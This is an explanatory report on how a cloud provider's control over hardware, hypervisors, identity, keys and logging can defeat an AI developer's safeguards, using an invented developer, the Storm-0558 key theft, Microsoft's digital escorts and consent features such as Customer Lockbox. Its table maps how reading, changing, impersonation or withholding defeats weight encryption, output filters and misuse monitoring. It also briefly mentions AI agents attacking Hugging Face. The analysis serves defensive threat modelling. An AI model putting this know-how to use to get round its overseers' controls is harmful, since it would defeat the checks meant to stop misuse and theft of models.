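# The cloud provider's authority over its customers' safeguards

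## What does a cloud provider control beneath a customer's safeguards?

Cloud computing means renting computers over a network. A cloud provider owns the buildings and machines, and its customers run their own programs on them and pay for what they use. The few very large providers, chiefly Amazon (through Amazon Web Services, or AWS), Microsoft (through Azure) and Google, are called hyperscalers. Many AI developers train and run their models on rented machines because few own enough specialised hardware.

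A developer also builds safeguards around its model, which are controls that limit who can obtain, alter or misuse it. Examples include a rule about which employees may open a file, a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and a log of who did what. When the developer rents computing from a cloud provider, its safeguards run on the provider's machines. They also rely on the provider for services such as verifying who has logged in and holding the keys that unlock encrypted files. The protection a safeguard gives therefore depends partly on what the provider can do to the systems beneath it.

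### The layers of a rented system

The lowest layer is the building and the hardware inside it. Google's overview of its infrastructure security, last updated in June 2024, describes data centres with biometric checks, metal detectors and cameras, and server boards that the company designs itself. The next layer is firmware, the built-in code that runs before any operating system starts. Google fits its servers with security chips that establish each machine's identity, and its automated systems withhold network credentials from any machine that is not running the software and firmware Google has chosen for it. Later Google documentation of the Titanium hardware design also describes Caliptra, a component that gives each silicon package a unique identity and a way to report its own state.

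The next layer is the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server into separate virtual machines and runs beneath them. A customer who rents a virtual machine sees what looks like a complete computer, but the hypervisor allocates its memory and processor time. AWS's technical documentation outlines the traditional arrangement, in which a privileged management domain runs beside the customers' machines. This domain is called Dom0 in Xen and the parent partition in Microsoft's Hyper-V.

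The provider's management software, called the control plane, directs the hypervisor, creates machines, assigns permissions and changes settings. AWS's *Passive communications design* describes a hypervisor that acts on instructions sent by a separate controller over a private channel and never initiates communication itself. At Google, a system called Borg controls the services that run directly on the company's infrastructure, and Google counts its customers' virtual machines among those services.

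Three shared services complete the provider's part of the stack. The identity service establishes who is making a request. In Google Cloud, a front-end server passes the request to a central identity service, which checks the caller's credential and issues a ticket. The system then checks permissions, audit logging, quotas and billing before the request reaches the program that does the work. The key service stores encryption keys and uses them on request. Google encrypts stored data by default with keys that it owns and manages, and customers who want their own keys can create them in Google's Cloud KMS service. The logging service records who did what.

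The developer's software runs on top of all this: an operating system inside the virtual machine, the model, and the programs that screen its answers and watch for misuse.

### The root of authority and its four powers

The root of authority in a system is the party whose commands the other controls must accept and cannot check independently. On rented infrastructure that party is normally the provider. Suppose that a developer's program tests whether its memory is private. It can only question the operating system, which can only question the virtual hardware, which the hypervisor supplies. A false answer from the bottom looks the same at the top as a true one. (Some newer hardware can give a customer independent evidence about the layers beneath it, within limits.)

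This position gives the provider four distinct powers, and a safeguard may withstand one of them and fail against another.

The power to read is the ability to obtain data in usable form from memory, disks or network traffic. An AI developer's most valuable data of this kind are the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The power to change is the ability to alter the software, settings or records that a safeguard depends on. The power to impersonate is the ability to obtain a credential that the rest of the system accepts as belonging to an authorised person or program. The power to withhold is the ability to stop a machine, lock an account or refuse the use of a key.

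Some providers may not be able to exercise all four powers at will. AWS has gone furthest in restricting the power to read. According to AWS, typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to the system, whereas its own Nitro design gives operators only a restricted set of commands and has no equivalent of an all-powerful "root" user. AWS says its operators have no mechanism for reaching customers' virtual machines on Nitro servers. If that is right, an AWS employee cannot simply read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. But AWS also designs the restricted commands and updates the system in the background, so the restriction lasts only as long as AWS maintains it. The claim also covers only access to virtual machines, not who can change a permission, issue a credential or switch a machine off.

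Google's systems can enforce a two-person rule, under which an engineer needs a second authorised engineer's approval before a sensitive operation. The rule is a real obstacle to a single rogue employee, but much less of one to Google itself, which appoints the approvers and maintains the identity system that recognises them.

### An invented developer with six safeguards

Tarn, an invented developer, keeps its model on virtual machines rented from one provider. It encrypts the weights in storage and lets only employees with certain roles access them. Two employees must approve any new version of the model before release. A filter screens the model's answers, a monitoring program looks for customers trying to misuse the model, and an audit log records every administrative action. For convenience, Tarn keeps the encryption key, the employee accounts and the log in the provider's services.

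Each cell in the table below gives the layer at which a power can defeat a safeguard, and how. "No" means the power does not defeat the safeguard on its own. The entries describe what control of a layer makes possible in a conventional design, not what any named provider has done or has a tool to do.

| Safeguard | Read | Change | Impersonate | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight encryption | Hypervisor or hardware: the weights lie decrypted in memory while the model runs | Key service: a new rule admits another user to the key | Identity service: a false employee requests the key | No: the weights become unusable, not exposed |
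| Role-based permissions | No | Control plane: an edited role grants access | Identity service: a false employee holds the right role | No: staff lose access, and outsiders gain none |
| Two-person release approval | No | Control plane: a different model replaces the approved one | Identity service: one party supplies both approvals | No: releases stop |
| Output filter | Hypervisor or hardware: copied weights run elsewhere without it | Control plane: traffic goes around the filter | Identity service: a false engineer turns it off | Control plane: only if the model keeps answering without it |
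| Misuse monitoring | Hypervisor or hardware: copied weights run elsewhere unwatched | Logging: altered records hide the misuse | Identity service: misuse appears under a trusted account | Logging: the program receives nothing to examine |
| Audit log | No | Logging: entries disappear or acquire false contents | Identity service: entries name the wrong person | Logging: recording stops |

Impersonation defeats all six. For example, Tarn's release tool appears to require approval from two people, but it receives only two login tokens, both issued by the provider's identity service. Anyone who controls that service can issue both tokens, and the tool cannot distinguish them from real ones. Physical security keys would not help much, because they prove an employee's presence to the identity service, and the release tool still receives only the token that the service issues afterwards.

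Withholding is the weakest of the powers against Tarn's secrets, but its effect depends on how the system is designed to respond when its filter is unavailable. If the system "fails closed", the model stops answering and Tarn loses some business. Other systems "fail open", so the model keeps running without the safeguard, usually because the operator would rather tolerate a gap in screening than an outage.

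Reading the weights has the widest consequences, because someone who copies them can move them to other machines. Tarn's filter, monitoring and log still work on the original system, but they do not apply to the copy.

Tarn's arrangement has a real precedent. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes research computers built on Microsoft's Azure. OpenAI's own approval system, AccessManager, required several people to approve access to storage containing model weights, and its grants for sensitive resources expired after a set period. But the identity system beneath AccessManager was Microsoft's Entra ID, and access to the weight storage required authentication and authorisation through Azure. OpenAI intended these controls to reduce the risk of unauthorised internal access and of stolen employee accounts, and nothing suggests that they did this poorly, but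 they depended on Azure. The set-up has since changed. A more recent job advertisement, OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, refers to identity systems that protect model weights across several cloud environments.

### Why more layers may add little

Security engineers commonly defend a system with several layers so that an attacker must get through all of them. If the layers fail independently, the chance that they all fail together is much smaller than the chance that any one of them fails. In a hypothetical system with five independent layers, each with a 0.1 probability of failing, the chance that all five fail together is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

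Now add a 0.01 chance that a single shared authority defeats all five at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If *c* is the chance of the common cause, *p* the chance that any one layer fails on its own and *n* the number of layers, the total is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*ⁿ = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.01

or about a thousand times the earlier figure. Almost all of the risk now comes from the shared authority, and the five layers hardly enter into it.

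By the same formula, adding a sixth, equally good layer on the same provider lowers the total by less than a tenth of one per cent. Moving one of the existing five layers out of the shared authority's reach lowers it about tenfold, to about 0.001, because the common cause then succeeds only if the separate layer also happens to fail, with a combined chance of 0.01 × 0.1.

These numbers are assumptions, and the 0.01 is not an estimate of how likely a hyperscaler is to act against a customer. Real layers are also never fully independent, since the same engineers often build all of them. But the numbers could be quite wrong without changing the conclusion about where the risk lies, because the common cause contributes more than the five independent layers as long as its probability exceeds about one in a hundred thousand.

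Developers already apply this reasoning to supporting services inside their own systems, and a cloud provider is a much larger supporting service. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes how it tightened its research environments after its agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and designed its network controls so that one compromised workload or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks.

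### The shared responsibility model

Customers rarely discuss this dependence, partly because of the standard way of thinking about cloud security. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, from the host operating system and virtualisation layer down to the physical building, and the customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud. This division dates back to at least 2011. GCN (2011), a trade publication for government technology staff, reported that C.J. Moses, an AWS security chief, told an audience in Washington that "everything from the hypervisor down is my problem".

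The model works well as a division of labour, because it shows a customer which systems to patch and which to leave alone. But it covers only who must do the work, and it assumes that both parties want the work done. A company that is responsible for a layer also has authority over it, and the model has no step for considering what would happen if that company were hostile or acting under someone else's orders. AWS says that a customer "fully inherits" its physical and environmental controls, which means the customer gets their protection but is also subject to AWS's power over those layers.

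The provider's control over identity is easy to overlook. *Describe the shared responsibility model*, a Microsoft training unit, lists accounts and identities among the customer's permanent responsibilities, but adds that the provider runs the authentication platform for services above the level of rented machines. Both statements are true, because the customer decides who its users are and the provider's software checks whether a given request comes from one of them.

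Google is dissatisfied with the standard shared responsibility model and proposes "shared fate" instead. The difficulties it lists include misconfigured systems, changing regulations, uncertainty over where to keep encryption keys, confusion during incidents, and persistent outside attackers. It does not list the provider as a possible source of harm. Its remedies are secure default settings, ready-made designs, an insurance programme and, in general, a closer partnership with Google. This is probably good advice for most customers, since Google says most cloud breaches result directly from misconfiguration, but a closer partnership does not protect them against a threat that comes through Google.

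Google takes more care when it is the tenant. It keeps some servers in data centres that other companies run, where it installs its own biometric systems, cameras and metal detectors, independent of the operator's.

### Renting machines, or handing over the model

The line between customer and provider also moves with the kind of service, and for an AI developer two arrangements matter.

In one arrangement, the developer rents machines and runs the model on them, as Tarn does. AWS gives the example of its Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), where the customer manages each virtual machine's operating system, applications and firewall settings. To interfere with Tarn's output filter, a provider has to access Tarn's machine from the layer beneath it or pose as one of Tarn's engineers.

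In the other arrangement, the provider serves the developer's model to customers through its own platform, such as Amazon Bedrock. This most closely matches what AWS calls an abstracted service, such as its S3 storage, in which AWS runs the infrastructure, operating system and platform, and customers send requests to an address and receive results. Customers' questions and the model's answers therefore normally pass through the provider's software. The provider may also run the filter and keep the logs, in which case the developer may see only as much of the traffic as the contract and the platform allow. The provider can then change a safeguard without any intrusion, because it already operates that safeguard.

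Details vary between platforms, and a developer can negotiate over them. But a developer that runs a model on rented machines and also has the provider serve a copy has, in effect, two sets of safeguards. Good control over the rented machines gives the developer no assurance about the provider's copy.

### Safeguards against a seizure of power

An ordinary business can sensibly trust its cloud provider, which has contracts to honour, a reputation to lose, and more security engineers than nearly any customer could employ. The case is different for safeguards meant to stop an AI system from helping someone take power illegitimately.

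Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that a coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could do these people's work and so remove that check. They include heads of government and leaders of AI companies among those who might attempt such a coup, and they want developers to adopt rules against using AI this way and technical means of enforcing them.

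Tarn's six safeguards are technical means of this kind. They would hinder a thief, a dishonest customer or a single disloyal employee, all of whom have to get through the safeguards themselves. A head of government who can give orders to the provider, or an executive who runs it, can instead act through the infrastructure the safeguards run on. Such a person needs the cooperation of enough provider staff to use one of the four powers, which may be far fewer people than a coup once required. The provider also has weaker commercial reasons to behave well in this case, because a group that expects to control the courts and the regulators has less to fear from a breach of contract.

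A provider's power to withhold service can also be a safeguard. If a developer's own leaders try to seize power, a provider outside their control may be one of the few parties able to stop them, and it would do so by withholding service. A developer that became fully independent of its provider would remove that check. So the number of people at a provider who can use each power, and the number who would have to agree, matter as much as whether the provider has those powers.

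## How can a provider's staff reach a customer's environment?

Cloud providers say that their employees seldom need to see what customers store or run. Google Cloud (2025) denies its staff access to customer data by default, and Microsoft says that most of its support and operations work requires none. But machines fail, customers ask for help and attackers break in, so both companies keep procedures for letting an employee through. (AWS claims instead that its operators have no way into virtual machines on its Nitro servers.)

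Google allows its staff to open customer data for four reasons: a customer's request for support, an outage or failed tool, a legal demand from a third party, and a review that Google starts itself. Other routes into a customer's environment do not require an employee to open the data. A program may process it automatically, a technician may work on the hardware, or an engineer may change the underlying software.

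### Just-in-time access

An administrator with standing access holds a powerful permission even when no task requires it. Anyone who steals that administrator's login gets the permission too, and a disloyal administrator can misuse it at any time. The usual remedy is just-in-time access, where the administrator requests the permission for a particular task and loses it afterwards.

Microsoft describes the procedure for Azure roughly as follows.

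1. A support engineer works on a customer's ticket with standard tools and the data that the service generates about itself. If that fails, the engineer asks the just-in-time service for greater permissions.
2. The service checks the request automatically. It considers which resources the request covers, what level of permission it seeks, and whether the engineer has logged in with more than a password or uses an isolated identity.
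3. Depending on the rule that applies, another Microsoft employee, such as a support lead or an engineering manager, may also have to approve.
4. If the work needs direct access to customer data, and the customer has turned on Microsoft's consent feature, Customer Lockbox, the customer must agree as well.
5. The engineer receives the permission for a stated period.

Google's process is similar. An employee must already be on an access control list for the data, use a trusted device and log in with a physical security key. They then give a justification, such as a ticket number, and an internal tool checks it against their role and the circumstances. According to Google Cloud, access ends when the justification closes, and only staff directly linked to the case can use it.

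Google is less clear about whether a second person must always agree. Google Cloud's statement of principles says that staff cannot access customer data unless another individual approves, but the list of conditions in the same document calls for a colleague's approval only "if required by the tools". An older white paper, Google Cloud (2020), said that some cases required several employees to cooperate. If approval is required only in some cases, a developer still has to worry about a lone insider in the others.

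Just-in-time access shortens the time in which a stolen or misused account is dangerous, but it does not necessarily reduce the number of people eligible to request access. The service that grants permissions is software, so anyone who can change its rules effectively has standing access.

### Support tickets and engineering work

A support ticket is the route a customer controls best, because the customer usually opens it. At Google, customer care staff see only data of low sensitivity. If Tarn, the invented developer, lost access to the storage holding its model weights, these staff would see the storage bucket's name but not the weights. Harder problems go to people with wider powers. Google Cloud's 2020 paper describes how problems pass from front-line representatives to technical support engineers, and then to the software and reliability engineers who build and run the service.

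The provider may also start work itself after noticing a fault. Microsoft applies its just-in-time procedure to these cases too, but some exposure happens by accident. For example, an Azure network team might record traffic on a network device to diagnose a problem and capture customer data. The engineers have permission to work on the platform, and nobody asks the customer. Microsoft says that such incidents rarely reveal meaningful quantities of data and suggests that customers encrypt their data with keys they manage.

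Google logs staff access in Access Transparency, and the customer can read the entries almost immediately. Each entry shows what the employee did, from which office and why. The customer has to turn the log on, and only some services support it. Microsoft records each Customer Lockbox request, with its approval, denial or expiry, in logs that the customer can read.

### Emergencies and investigations

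Emergency access, often called "break glass" access, is provider access outside the normal approval procedure. Google Cloud's *Overview of administrative access controls* defines an emergency as an urgent threat to the integrity of Google's services or infrastructure, or to a customer's services or content. Engineers then use tools that reach customer data directly. They still have to be on the relevant access list and give a reason, and Google's security response team audits what they did. They do not need the customer's approval, even if the customer normally requires it, and the request appears in the log as "auto-approved".

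Microsoft's definition covers urgent action to restore a service, prevent the loss or corruption of data, or investigate a security or abuse incident. The company says these events are rare and mostly do not require customer data. It does not name an approver for them in its description of Customer Lockbox.

This exception is reasonable, because a provider that had to wait for thousands of customers to reply during an outage might lose their data. But the provider alone decides what counts as an emergency, and a customer may learn of the access only afterwards, from a log.

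A security or abuse investigation also begins with the provider. Google says it starts reviews because of security concerns, fraud, abuse or compliance audits. In its example, an automated system detects a virtual machine mining bitcoin, Google's staff confirm that malware is responsible, and Google removes it. Most customers would welcome that, but the example shows that an investigation can let staff change a customer's machine as well as read from it.

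Google reserves legal demands for its lawyers, who alone can create a valid justification for that kind of access.

### Automated systems and the software beneath

Providers' programs handle customer data constantly. Some of Google's programs, for example, periodically compute a short fingerprint of stored content to check for corruption. Google Cloud leaves this automated access out of Access Transparency logs because, it says, no human can view or export what the programs handle. If an employee uses an automated path to reach the content indirectly, Google counts that as human access and logs it.

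That distinction is only as reliable as the controls on the programs. Each program, or "job", on Google's infrastructure runs under an identity, which several jobs may share, and uses cryptographic credentials to prove it to other services. Google generally lets only the reliability engineers responsible for a service deploy or modify jobs under that service's identity. An engineer who could secretly change a trusted job might therefore obtain data without requesting personal access.

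Google's defence is Binary Authorization for Borg, which checks that someone has reviewed and approved production software before deployment, particularly software that can reach sensitive data. It alerts the service's owners when a deployment fails this check, and a central security team watches for exceptions. Google Cloud claims only that this "reduces the potential" for an employee, or a compromised account, to act alone. The system is not designed to stop a change that Google's own reviewers have approved.

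The customer is unlikely to notice such a change. Google's checks on deployed software produce "deployment integrity logs", and Google Cloud's 2020 paper states that customers cannot see them. The 2025 version still describes them as internal. Tarn could therefore see that a support engineer had opened one of its files but have no record of a hypervisor update that made every file readable.

### Contractors and physical access

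Providers also give work to other companies. Google uses outside customer-support vendors, assesses their security and privacy practices, and publishes a list of the subcontractors, or "subprocessors", that help provide its services. Customers can read the list but do not choose who is on it. Microsoft also refers to "personnel and subprocessors" when describing who performs support. A contractor may go through the same approval software as an employee, but the provider relies on another company to hire and supervise that contractor.

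Whoever controls the building controls physical access to the servers. Google's entry checks limit who can get into its data centres, and its default encryption makes a stolen disk much less useful. Encryption gives less protection against a technician working on a running server, because the machine has already decrypted the data it is using. Access Transparency covers administrative access to customer data, so a customer would probably see no log entry for someone opening a server cabinet.

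### The signing key that opened any mailbox

In 2023, intruders bypassed all these procedures by obtaining something that Microsoft's systems already trusted.

The identity service signs each login token with a secret key, and other services check the signature before they let the user in. Anyone who has the key can therefore create a valid token in another user's name without that user's password.

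In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to break into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The group had links to the Chinese government, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry members. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, R. Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

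The key should not have worked on government mailboxes, because Microsoft ran separate identity systems for consumers and organisations, and this key belonged to the consumer system. But Microsoft had begun listing the active keys of both systems in one place without properly updating the software that had to tell them apart, so its hosted email service, Exchange Online, accepted signatures made with consumer keys on organisations' accounts. The key and the flaw together gave the group full access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

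The key was also too old to be in use. Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021, but that year stopped replacing consumer keys entirely after a large outage linked to its manual replacement process. The company had no automatic alert to tell staff how old the active keys were.

The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the theft through an alert it had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which searched a log of mailbox access for unusual activity. It had that log only because it paid for a premium licence. Other victims could not reconstruct what had happened to them, because Microsoft had not kept these records for customers without the licence. It turned on the extra logging for them after the attack.

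Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the intruders got the key but had not settled on one when the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review. In September 2023 the company said publicly that the key had probably leaked in a "crash dump", a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. In November it told the Board it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the public statement until March 2024. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

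Storm-0558 was an outside group, and Microsoft found no evidence that a malicious insider had helped it. The case is still relevant to what a provider could do, because the group's access came from a key that Microsoft held as a normal part of running the service. The group is only proven to have reached Exchange Online, but the Board found that the key could also have opened other applications that relied on Microsoft's identity system. An intruder with a comparable key to Tarn's identity service could supply both approvals for a release.

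Other providers had designed their systems to make a stolen key less useful. Where possible, Google uses tokens that it records in a database when it issues them, so it can detect forgeries. AWS derives narrowly limited signing keys for each customer's users and ties each signature to a specific action. Oracle requires each customer to have its own pair of keys. These measures work well against thieves but less well against the provider, because a company that runs the database can issue a false token and record it as real.

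The Board also recommended that providers log all access to customers' business data, including their own access, let customers read the logs at no extra charge, and keep the logs for at least six months.

### Supervisors who could not judge the work

The US Defense Department requires anyone who handles its most sensitive cloud data to be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident, but much of Microsoft's engineering workforce is abroad, including in China. In July 2025 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had dealt with this for nearly a decade by using "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances who supervised every session and carried out the foreign engineers' instructions.

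A session began when an engineer, who might be in China, filed a ticket. An escort accepted it and met the engineer on a video call. The engineer briefly explained the task, such as a firewall update, and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the federal system. These systems held data just below the "classified" level, including material that directly supported military operations.

Many escorts lacked the skills to tell whether the commands were safe. In January 2025, Insight Global, a contractor that supplied escorts, advertised a post starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a clearance, and technical skills were only preferred. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, said that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea". He thought that an escort provided a recording and a witness,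 and that the damage an engineer could do was limited in any case.

Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts were trained in protecting data, and that an employee in the United States reviewed requests through an internal process called "Lockbox", though it would not explain how that process worked. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who said he had helped develop the arrangement, said audit logs and other safeguards made the remaining risk minimal. ProPublica found no known attack by an escorted engineer, but that is weak evidence that none occurred if the escorts could not recognise one.

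Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department cloud systems that month. It also confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud, a separate service for public-sector customers.

The government responded by regulating both the escorts' competence and the engineers' nationality. In September 2025, ProPublica reported, the Defense Department issued rules requiring escorts to be technically qualified in the system concerned. Providers must also log the identities of the escort and the escorted person, the escorted person's country of origin, and the commands run. In December, according to ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*, a new law barred people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the department's cloud systems.

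An approver's technical competence matters just as much in ordinary just-in-time access. A manager who approves a request usually sees a reason and a list of permissions, not every command the engineer will later type. The approval stops someone with no plausible reason for access, but it is much weaker against an engineer who has a real ticket and a harmful script.

### What auditors have tested

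Google Cloud says its products regularly undergo independent audits and certifications. Microsoft says SOC 2 audits, in which an accounting firm examines a service company's controls, validate the controls on its staff's access to customer data in core online services. Neither company says in these statements what the auditors tested or which exceptions they found. The audits are therefore some evidence that a procedure exists and that staff generally follow it. For more specific claims, such as Google's statement that engineers cannot bypass an access list during an outage, customers have only the provider's word unless a detailed audit report covers them.

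The escort case is a reason for caution even when an assessor has reviewed how a provider's staff get access. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, relies on assessors that providers hire and pay. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had demonstrated the escort process to its assessor, Kratos, but not directly to federal officials. In the 125-page security plan it gave the Defense Department in February 2025, Microsoft described escorts for "non-screened personnel" but did not mention that these people might be foreigners working abroad. Kratos strongly denied a former Microsoft employee's accusation that companies pay it for the result they want.

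Government reviewers can also approve a service they do not fully understand. ProPublica's *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* cites an internal FedRAMP report from late 2024, which said that poor documentation had left reviewers with a "lack of confidence" in assessing GCC High, a Microsoft service for sensitive government data. FedRAMP authorised it anyway, with a warning to agencies that might buy it.

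The Cyber Safety Review Board's review was a harder test, because Microsoft was not the Board's client and the Board compared Microsoft's controls with those of competitors. However, the Board reviewed the identity system and did not measure how often Microsoft employees opened customers' data.

Neither Google nor Microsoft appears to publish how often its staff access customer data. Google Cloud says that staff access in services with Access Transparency usually results from support requests and that its own reviews are rare, but it gives no totals. The nearest public figure comes from an Insight Global employee, who told ProPublica that a team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's engineers in China. That figure covers one contractor's work on federal systems, and an interaction did not necessarily expose customer data. A customer with Access Transparency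 can count how many times the logs show staff accessing its data, but it has no industry figure to compare that count with.

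## What can a customer refuse through Customer Lockbox and similar features?

Most approvals for staff access come from inside the provider. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox and Google's Access Approval also require someone at the customer to agree before an engineer opens the customer's data. Both features are optional, and they are best suited to support and repair work, because the customer and the provider want the same thing in those cases.

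### One request, from ticket to expiry

Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, runs its model on Azure and has turned on Customer Lockbox. The feature is free, but Tarn needs one of Microsoft's Azure support plans. A Global Administrator, the most powerful role in a customer's Microsoft account, also has to enable it for the whole organisation. The analyst Miller (2026) notes in *Azure Lockbox Helps Customers Control Data Access by Microsoft* that customers who buy Azure support from another company may be unable to use it.

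One of Tarn's virtual machines stops responding. An employee tries the usual fixes, then opens a support ticket. Microsoft's engineer can't find the fault with standard tools and asks the just-in-time service for more access. Microsoft first runs its own checks on the request. Tarn has no say at this stage, and gets one only if the engineer needs to open customer data to fix the fault.

This engineer, however, wants a remote desktop session on the machine, which Microsoft has given as an example of direct access to customer data. The just-in-time service therefore withholds permission and creates a Lockbox request. Its scope determines who may answer it. Azure groups a customer's resources into subscriptions. A request for resources in one subscription goes to anyone with the Owner role there, or with a narrower role called Azure Customer Lockbox Approver for Subscription. A request for the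 tenant, the customer's whole organisation in Microsoft's identity system, goes to the Global Administrators.

The approvers get an email, sign in to the Azure portal and find the request, with a link to the ticket that explains it. If one of them approves, the engineer gets access for the period stated in the request. The engineer gets no access if an approver refuses or if nobody answers within four days. Azure's activity log records the request and its outcome, except for tenant requests, which go into the audit log of Entra, Microsoft's identity service.

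Microsoft has a separate Customer Lockbox for Microsoft 365, its office software. Its time limits are shorter than Azure's. According to Microsoft, a request expires after 12 hours, and an approved engineer has at most four hours of access. The audit log also records what the engineer did, under the user name "Microsoft Operator". For Azure, Microsoft describes log entries only for the request and the decision. A developer that keeps its weights in Azure and discusses them in Teams, Microsoft's chat program, has to watch both systems.

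### What Microsoft leaves out

Microsoft lists three situations in which Customer Lockbox for Azure does not ask the customer.

In an emergency, Microsoft staff can act without a Lockbox request. Microsoft's current wording extends this exclusion to investigations of security or abuse incidents as well as urgent repairs. A version of the same document from about 2024 mentioned only restoring access and protecting data. Microsoft may simply have written down what it already did, but for a developer who fears a hostile provider, the addition matters more than the original text. A provider would find it hard to invent a major outage, since thousands of other customers would notice that their services were working. It could more easily open an investigation, which investigators have good reasons to keep secret. An AI developer is also a plausible subject for an investigation, because some of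 its users will try to misuse its model.

Microsoft also makes no request when an engineer troubleshooting the Azure platform is "inadvertently exposed" to customer data, for instance by recording network traffic. This exclusion depends on the engineer's intent, which software cannot check, and an engineer could deliberately make the same recording to capture Tarn's data. The recording probably would not yield a full set of model weights, which are very large and which Tarn can encrypt before they cross the network. It could still yield smaller things of value, such as users' questions or login tokens, wherever the traffic was unencrypted.

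Finally, external legal demands for data do not trigger a request for the customer's approval. Microsoft answers "No" to the question of whether the office version of Customer Lockbox protects against demands from law enforcement agencies or other third parties. It adds that it always tries to redirect a subpoena to the customer. A developer worried that its provider could be forced to hand over data therefore cannot use Customer Lockbox to refuse, and may not learn of the demand if the law forbids Microsoft to disclose it.

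Customer Lockbox also covers only access to customer data. An engineer may not need that access to route traffic around Tarn's output filter or shut down the machine that runs its misuse monitoring, so Tarn might have no request to refuse.

### Google's gate and Google's log

Google's Access Transparency logs what Google's staff do with a customer's data, and its Access Approval lets the customer refuse them access. Google Cloud's *Access Approval documentation* describes controls designed to ensure that staff "can't access Customer Data stored on Google Cloud without your explicit consent", but whether a customer gets this protection depends heavily on a setting.

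Google Cloud's Access Approval has three modes. "Transparency" only records access. "Streamlined support" automatically admits support staff who are working on the customer's own tickets and requires approval for all other access. "Access Approval" requires approval every time. The default depends on how the customer sets up the feature. Google Cloud gives "Transparency" as the default for customers who enrol through its web console. *AccessApprovalSettings*, its reference for programmers, describes this mode as "All accesses are pre-approved instantly." According to the same reference, if a customer configures the feature through software and sets no policy, every request needs approval.

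In the full mode, a request lists the resource, the reason, the country of the employee's office, the country the employee is working from, and the time when access would end. If nobody answers, access stays denied, and Google dismisses the request after 14 days at the latest. Google Cloud's *Approving Access Approval requests* explains that an approval admits any Google employee who matches its terms, such as the same justification and location, rather than one named person. The approval also covers everything inside the resource, and by default Google asks for access to a whole project. Google Cloud recommends that customers set approvals to last 30 days, though they can choose an earlier date or revoke an approval at any time. But a hurried administrator at Tarn could give a large group of engineers access to all of Tarn's storage for a month.

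Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* sets out the cases that the log omits, and Access Approval has the same gaps. Google makes no entry when

- the law forbids it to notify the customer;
- the customer has given the employee access through its own permission settings (an ordinary audit log can record this instead);
- the work does not target customer data, as when an engineer asks for the average size of records across many customers' databases;
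- the employee sees only names, such as those of projects, storage buckets and virtual machines;
- the access comes from Google's standard automated systems and code.

The customer also has no say over the urgent requests that Google marks "auto-approved". Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval* mentions only time-sensitive outages as a reason, but its *Anatomy of an Access Approval request* adds legal requests. The customer cannot refuse access for a legal demand, and will see an auto-approved entry only when Google is allowed to disclose it. An empty log can therefore mean either that there was no access or that Google has to keep the access secret. Access Approval is still better than Customer Lockbox here, because Customer Lockbox creates no request for any legal demand.

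Google turns off auto-approval for customers of two stricter services, EU Data Boundary with Access Justifications and Sovereign Controls by Partners. Other customers can require approvals signed with their own key and combine them with Key Access Justifications, which attaches a stated reason to each use of an encryption key.

According to Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*, a log entry shows the employee's type of job, the company that employs them and the kind of permission they used. An entry for permission to read data confirms only that the employee could have read it. The job title "Support Agent" means the accessor is an AI system, and the entry then gives no location. Some entries record changes, such as staff setting a resource's permissions or suspending a virtual machine. Tarn could learn from this log that someone at Google had changed its access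 rules or stopped its monitoring program, even if nobody had opened a file.

Refusing access to Google's staff has drawbacks. In its developer documentation, Google Cloud has advised against using Access Approval for projects that need high availability and quick support. Google's service-level agreements, which set the standard of service it promises, do not cover a disruption to the extent that the customer's use of Access Approval contributed to it.

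AWS appears to have no general feature of this kind. It says instead that its operators cannot access virtual machines on its Nitro servers. If that is right, it is better than a consent feature, because a customer's administrator cannot approve access by mistake. But the customer still gets no request to refuse if AWS changes a permission or switches off a machine.

| Feature | Trigger | Approver | If nobody answers | Exclusions | Who enforces it |
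|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer Lockbox for Azure | An engineer needs direct access to customer data | Subscription Owner or dedicated approver; Global Administrator for the tenant | Denied after four days | Emergencies, including security and abuse investigations; inadvertent exposure; legal demands | Microsoft |
| Customer Lockbox for Microsoft 365 | An engineer needs access to customer content | Global Administrator or dedicated approver | Denied after 12 hours | Legal demands | Microsoft |
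| Google Access Approval, full mode | Staff need access to customer data | Holder of an Access Approval role that allows approval | Denied; dismissed after 14 days at the latest | Everything that Access Transparency omits; auto-approval for outages and legal requests | Google |
| Google Access Transparency | Staff access customer data | None | Access goes ahead, and Google logs it | Secret legal demands; automated systems; access the customer granted; names and data not counted as the customer's | Google |
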